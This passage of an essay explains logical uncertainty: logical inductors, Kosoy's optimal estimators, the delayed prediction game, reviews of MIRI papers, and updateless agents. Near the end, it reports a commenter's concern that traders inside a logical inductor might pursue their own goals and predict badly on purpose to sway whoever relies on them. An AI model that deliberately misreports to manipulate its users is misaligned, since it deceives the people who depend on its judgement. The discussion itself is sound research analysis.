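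The theorems also measure time in days, without accounting for how long each day's prices take to compute. The time to compute day n's prices can't be polynomial in n if the statements can describe the market's own program. For each n, take a statement that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. If the prices took polynomial time, an efficient trader could compute each one in advance, then buy a share if it was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time. By waiting for each bet to pay out before making the next, it would never risk more than 50 cents, so it would exploit the market. The rule about continuous orders doesn't prevent this, because the trader computes the price itself and its order is therefore a fixed number.

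Stricter time limits on the traders would allow a faster market, but the market would also miss more patterns. The algorithm also does not prioritize questions. A logical inductor spreads its computation over all of mathematics, even if the programmer choosing between quicksort and mergesort only needs a good estimate for one dataset.

Some omissions would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), but this can't be proved. A logical inductor's probability for the claim then converges to something below 1, however many odd numbers it has checked. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can avoid every such failure while also being coherent in the limit and keeping an open mind about unprovable statements. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents more results on what computable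 inductive logics can't do.

Other recent work uses logical induction as a model for reasoners that have to act before they have a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove within a fixed budget that its opponent will, so it treats a nearly finished proof the same as no proof. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and revise it as more theorems were proved.

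*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It trains a model to reduce its losses to computationally limited bettors, using an adversary that learns to find profitable bets. It cites logical induction as a forerunner, but training against a particular class of bettors doesn't by itself provide logical induction's guarantee against every efficient trader.

### The best estimate on average

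Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, asks for the best efficient answer to one type of question, which avoids the need for a market in all mathematical statements. In her opening example, a car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. The 1/ln N rule gives a probability of 6.3% for a number of this size. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to 6.3% × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 24%. Kosoy rounds the first figure to 6% and gets 22%. Either estimate makes betting that it is prime worthwhile, since the bet breaks even at 9.1%. The number is actually composite (271 × 28,099).

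She considers a set of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over them. Let c(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P, which runs in a time polynomial in k, is optimal if for every other such estimator Q

E[(P(x) − c(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − c(x))²] + ε(k)

where E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. Kosoy also studies versions in which ε shrinks more slowly or the estimator receives a short string of extra information, called advice.

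A closely related condition requires the average of (P(x) − c(x))S(x) to be close to zero for every efficient function S. If S(x) is the number of shares that a trader buys at price P(x), this means that no efficient trader makes a substantial average profit or loss. The condition also carries over to sums. If two types of answer are mutually exclusive and each has an estimator that meets the condition, the sum of the two estimators meets it for "one or the other", because the average errors add.

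Optimal estimators also pass a version of the Benford test. Suppose that, on a large family of statements, no efficient estimator beats the constant 0.301 by more than ε in mean squared error, so the constant is optimal. Let P be another optimal estimator, and let Q be the average of P and 0.301. The mean squared error of Q is the average of their two errors, minus a quarter of the mean squared distance between them. Q is also efficient, so it can't beat either of them by more than ε. The mean squared distance is therefore at most 4ε. If ε is 0.0001, P is typically within 0.02 of 0.301.

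Kosoy's condition allows large errors on a few statements if they have little effect on the average, whereas Garrabrant's test requires the probability for the nth statement to converge as n grows. The distribution must also cover many statements of each size. With only one statement of each size, an estimator that always gave 0 would beat one that always gave 0.301 whenever the statement was false, which would be about 70% of the time.

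Kosoy proves that for one choice of error bound, with enough advice, every problem of this type has an optimal estimator. The construction has little practical use because the advice is the best short program, and the proof does not require a way to find it. Her other main existence theorem covers problems where an algorithm can quickly generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A program can therefore choose the primes first and generate any number of questions about the smaller prime factor of a number, along with the answers.

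For such a problem, the estimator generates l⁴ examples, tries every program of up to l bits on them, and uses the one with the lowest total squared error. With l = 20, there are 160,000 examples and about two million programs, so answering one question takes about 3.4 × 10^11 runs. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, but l can grow slowly enough for the total time to stay polynomial.

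The examples come from the same distribution as the question, and their answers are available immediately. This avoids the delay that makes Garrabrant's game hard, but only for problems where someone can generate questions together with their answers. There is no obvious way to do this for the 10^n-th digit of pi, where the only known way to get answers is to compute the digits.

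## What a solution would give a reasoner, and doubts about its value

A learner that could match its advisors despite late answers would let a reasoner use rules of thumb without knowing in advance where each one works. Suppose the programmer choosing a sorting method has 20 rules for guessing which method will be faster, and deals with five kinds of dataset. There are 20^5, or 3.2 million, ways to assign a rule to each kind, and each assignment can be an advisor. If answers arrive promptly and all advisors start with equal weight, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best assignment by at most ln(3.2 million), or about 15, however many datasets it faces.

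With the right kind of guarantee, such a learner would also give the reasoner grounds for trusting estimates of computations it will never run. For example, the programmer can check the rules on small datasets but wants to rely on them for a dataset too large to sort twice.

### What each guarantee supports

A limit on badness applies to the learner's total loss, so it guarantees little about any single prediction. In the example, the mixture could give a probability of one in 3.2 million to a true answer that the best advisor was sure of and still stay within its limit. Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can occur under such a limit if no advisor has the true probabilities. The weights can oscillate forever, statements to which the learner gives a probability of 70% may not be true 70% of the time, and its estimate of an average can be arbitrarily bad.

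Even this much can't be achieved in Garrabrant's delayed game, and a reasoner using Kramár's learner can't tell whether it is currently far behind.

EvOp's predictions eventually converge to optimal ones if some advisor is optimal, which supports using rules of thumb in the long run. But a reasoner at item 1,000,000 can't tell from the theorem whether the predictions are close to optimal yet.

A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* raised the same problem in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which Open Philanthropy compiled while considering a grant to MIRI. The reviewer pointed out that someone who has to decide soon will use an early estimate and will want to know how close it is to its eventual value, but suspected that no algorithm could determine this.

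The suspicion is correct for any margin of error below one half. If an algorithm could tell when the estimate for a statement was within such a margin of its final value, one could wait until then and round the estimate. This would give 1 for every provable statement of arithmetic and 0 for every disprovable one, but logicians have proved that no algorithm that always gives an answer can separate the two.

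A reasoner needs a finite-time bound to know when to start trusting its estimates. EvOp has one, but the reasoner would also have to know that the bound's assumptions held, and with Garrabrant's delays the wait is far too long to be useful.

### Programs, oneself and larger systems

MIRI's interest in the subject came from the design of artificial agents. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that a smarter-than-human agent would do nearly all its reasoning under logical uncertainty, because it wouldn't always have the computing resources to work out the consequences of a plan, a piece of software or an observation.

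Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty even if nobody could run the algorithms in it, and they compared it to the theory of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method that searches the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without understanding the ideal method.

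An agent that reasons about itself has a more specific need for uncertainty about its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it knows its own program and is logically omniscient, it already knows that it will take, say, the $10. To compare this with the alternative, it has to calculate the expected payoff given that it takes the $5. But it gives that action a probability of zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero.

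A logically uncertain agent can give both actions a positive probability, but this doesn't ensure that it compares them sensibly. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to be disastrous and keeps going left. A prediction game can't correct this belief, because the learner's loss depends only on what actually happens, and the agent never sees what it would have found on the right with undamaged circuits.

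The need is clearer when an agent faces a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, notes that an agent playing against its copy should recognise that the copy will make the same choice. Both programs are deterministic, so either "we both cooperate" or "we both betray" is logically impossible. The agent needs some way to reason about both outcomes before it knows which one is impossible.

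The third problem is reasoning about systems more capable than the reasoner. An agent that builds a smarter successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then it would already be as smart. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, people do something similar when they plan a driving route through an unfamiliar city and trust their future selves with the details. The delayed game is a simple model of this problem because the learner must judge long computations from short ones.

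Soares states the connection more broadly. He considers a function that takes an agent's next action and returns how good the world will be as a result. In his view, the whole problem of artificial intelligence is to find an action that makes this function's value large without being able to compute it exactly.

### What the reviewers made of the delays paper

Two outside experts and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers anonymously reviewed the paper on unbounded delays. None of them thought it contributed much to the theory of logical uncertainty.

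The first outside reviewer found gaps in the proof that EvOp converges. The number of tests between two advisors depends on chance, and the reviewer worried that whether further tests took place might reveal something about the outcome of the current one. If so, the rival's luck would no longer average zero. The proof also applied a bound for thresholds fixed in advance to a threshold that depended on chance, and it assumed without proof that the tests formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which only the present state affects what comes next. The reviewer expected that these gaps could be fixed with considerable effort.

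Soares, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". He said that Jessica Taylor, another author, had written clarifications of the first and third points. He didn't mention the second, for which the reviewer had suggested a repair. Ville's inequality also avoids that problem, because it holds for every number of tests at once.

The same reviewer asked what the algorithm was for. If all the items are computations of one kind, a learner will eventually see enough answers, so why would the delays matter? If there are several kinds, the learner needs some information about which kind it is facing, and the model seemed to leave that out.

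Delays can matter even with one kind of item. In the repeated coins example, a million items may depend on a single flip. The reviewer's point holds if the items are independent. For several kinds of item, Soares explained that the intended setup was a fixed list of all programs, which the reasoner runs in parallel, so that it might learn at time 10^19 that program 37 has halted with output 1. The item's number then identifies the program, and an advisor can inspect that program and abstain if it is not of the right kind. The model therefore does supply the missing information, though the paper could have made this clearer.

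The reviewer also asked why the paper didn't just use the standard method, which weights advisors by their past losses. Soares replied that the repeated coins were designed to make that method fail.

The second outside reviewer doubted whether that example called for a new standard of success. Regret in a random environment is a matter of expected losses, the reviewer argued, and by that measure the advisor at 1/2 does well. This is true under one of two definitions:

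- If one waits until the coins have landed, picks the best advisor and then takes the average over all possible results, the learner is competing with whichever gambler was lucky. No learner's average regret can then go to zero.
- If one calculates each advisor's expected loss first and then picks the best, the learner is competing with the advisor at 1/2, whose own regret is zero.

EvOp meets the second standard whenever one advisor is optimal for every item, because its expected extra loss per item tends to zero. The reviewer was therefore right that an existing definition could have been used, although the standard weighting method would still fail to meet it.

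The second reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, but also thought the main result was that the algorithm finishes in finite time. The main theorem is about convergence, which is harder to prove. The first reviewer estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two for a correct write-up. Even so, Soares agreed with almost all of the second review, including the judgment that the paper added little to existing knowledge.

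The internal reviewer's objection is the strongest reason to doubt that estimates can be trusted for computations nobody will run. Statisticians already knew that if the true rule is among a learner's candidates, the learner can find it even from an unrepresentative sample, since the true rule does best on any sample. Short computations are an unrepresentative sample of all computations. By assuming an optimal advisor, the paper assumes that a single rule works as well on long computations as on short ones, and the reviewer thought this avoided the fundamental difficulty.

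In the sorting example, a rule might be right about every dataset that fits in the computer's memory and wrong about larger ones. The rule isn't optimal in the paper's sense, and EvOp would eventually reject it, but only after some of the larger datasets had been sorted. A programmer who can test only small datasets has no evidence against it. Soares replied that the strong assumptions were part of what made it possible to predict such a wide range of computations. That explains why the theorem needs the assumptions, but the programmer still can't check whether they hold.

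### Whether the problem matters

The first outside reviewer called it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to use unbounded computing power to answer a question about limited computing power. Soares replied to a similar complaint about *Inductive Coherence* that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideal methods of induction are uncomputable, so he counted even an extremely slow algorithm as progress. This is a fair defence of a first step, but a theory of limited reasoning also has to explain how accurate a reasoner can be with a given amount of computation, and neither paper does.

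Soares conceded that neither paper was very compelling alone. He valued them as a pair because attempts to combine their methods had led to logical induction. Logical induction's use of patient weightings supports his account. The reviewers judged the papers before logical induction was public.

Before seeing the reviews, he had also put a 35% chance on outside reviewers calling the delays paper bad, 57% on their being indifferent and 8% on their calling it good. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had written beforehand that the ideas most useful for safe AI would probably be so simple at their core that reviewers would think they could have come up with them themselves. Even if that is true, reviewers react the same way to trivial results, so the reaction doesn't count in a paper's favour.

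The deeper dispute was whether a theory of logical uncertainty would make AI systems safer. The internal reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* doubted it, because a system that is guaranteed to reason well eventually can still be certain of something false in the meantime, while a system that misses a pattern can be safe if it is suitably unsure. The reviewer preferred work on faults in actual systems. For example, Q-learning, a common way of training systems by trial and error, tends to overestimate the value of situations, and a newer version called double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

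In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with MIRI about the related problem of how an agent could modify itself and be very confident of still pursuing the same goal. One difficulty is that an agent can't formally hold that everything it believes is true. Christiano accepted that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions.

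An internal reviewer of MIRI's paper on self-reference in formal proof cited Christiano's post in agreement and gave two reasons to doubt that the problem would be serious in practice. First, a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from its record, as people do. Second, the recent history of AI suggested that developers would train systems to reason well and test them, without ever having a principled account of how they reason. Christiano and MIRI's researchers also disagreed more generally about whether to concentrate on making such "messy" systems safe or on developing systems based on clear principles.

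Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the paradoxes of formal proof, and he didn't expect a strong understanding of early smarter-than-human systems by default. He traced the disagreement to two other judgements. He thought it would be much harder to make such systems safe without that understanding, and he was more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of system came first. Theorems about the delayed game have no bearing on either judgement, so someone could accept them all and still side with Christiano.

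The internal reviewer of the delays paper was critical of it but offered one of the better arguments for studying logical uncertainty. Learning systems often fail because none of their hypotheses is right. A designer can reduce this risk by using a very large class of hypotheses, such as all programs up to some length, but then the system can't compute all their predictions. This replaces errors about the world with errors of computation, which a theory of logical uncertainty might help to measure. The reviewer wasn't fully persuaded, because even a very large class can be wrong in some subtle way, and would rather make systems robust to such mistakes.

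### What to do with a logical fact once it is known

Predicting logical facts well does not settle how a reasoner should update on one after learning it. Demski and Garrabrant explain why the obvious method, treating a proof like any other evidence and applying Bayes' theorem, works badly. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so none of the reasoner's initial hypotheses is entirely correct. As the reasoner updates on more theorems, its beliefs swing wildly without approaching reasonable values.

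A logical inductor's beliefs do settle, but Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, describes a further difficulty for an agent that has to act on them. It already arises with ordinary facts, as in a card game from *Embedded Agency*. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at predicting how Alice reasons. These are her losses under two policies:

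| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. Before the draw, she therefore wants to commit to never showing her card. After drawing a low card, she would rather show it. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, what she cares about has changed, because she no longer counts her losses in the case where she draws a high card. An agent that can foresee this change has a reason to modify itself so that it won't act on what it learns.

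One remedy is for the agent to be "updateless", which means it chooses a complete policy using its original probabilities and follows it whatever it observes. An updateless Alice never shows a card and doesn't want to change her policy later.

The draw can be replaced with a distant digit of pi, where an odd digit counts as high. Before computing the digit, Alice gives each case a probability of 50% and wants to commit to silence. Once she finds that the digit is even, the odd case is a contradiction, not just something that didn't happen. To keep to her policy, she has to keep giving weight to a world she knows is impossible.

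She also can't refuse to learn logical facts, because she needs to compute things to choose a good policy. She can't easily list every possible policy in advance either. Ten yes-or-no computations have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so if she has two actions to choose from, there are 2^1,024 policies, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

Logical induction doesn't provide the fixed probabilities that an updateless agent needs. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of the 10^100th binary digit of pi. On day 10, in a market based on the axioms of arithmetic, a share that pays a dollar if the digit is 0 would trade at about 50 cents. By day 10^100, traders would have computed the digit and traded on it, moving the price close to zero or a dollar even though no one had explicitly updated the market. There is then no reliable way to work out what the prices would have been if the digit had been different.

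The delayed prediction game has the same difficulty. An experimenter can give a learner a false answer and see how its later predictions change. But an advisor that has done the computation can ignore the false answer, and the learner may follow that advisor. The learner's predictions then mix what would follow from the false answer with what follows from the true one.

Benson-Tilsen proposes looking for a "thin" prior, a set of starting probabilities that meets these requirements:

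1. Computing the probabilities more precisely must not bring in new logical facts.
2. The prior must contain enough knowledge to predict the consequences of different policies.
3. The agent must be able to benefit from any amount of further computation by feeding in the results explicitly.

Such a prior could be a function that takes a list of supposed results, true or false, and returns probabilities for everything else. It may start with some logical facts built in, since only facts the agent learns later create conflict between its earlier and later selves.

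A simpler option is to stop the reasoning at an early point and use the beliefs held then to choose which computations to run and how to act on the results. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "small" prior and credits the idea to "Paul", presumably Christiano. It would probably be stable, but all anyone could say about the agent is that it does whatever seemed best at that early point. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if people understood it well enough to predict what the agent would do.

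A commenter thought that hidden updating was a problem even for a reasoner that only makes predictions. Some traders might have goals of their own and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the market. At any finite time, people might then have good reason to distrust a logical inductor's judgement, even if it had long ago learned every logical fact they knew.

Benson-Tilsen also doubted whether mathematics alone could identify a good thin prior, because what would have followed from a false result may depend partly on human judgement. The commenter agreed, but thought one should still be able to find a prior that was not "actively bad".
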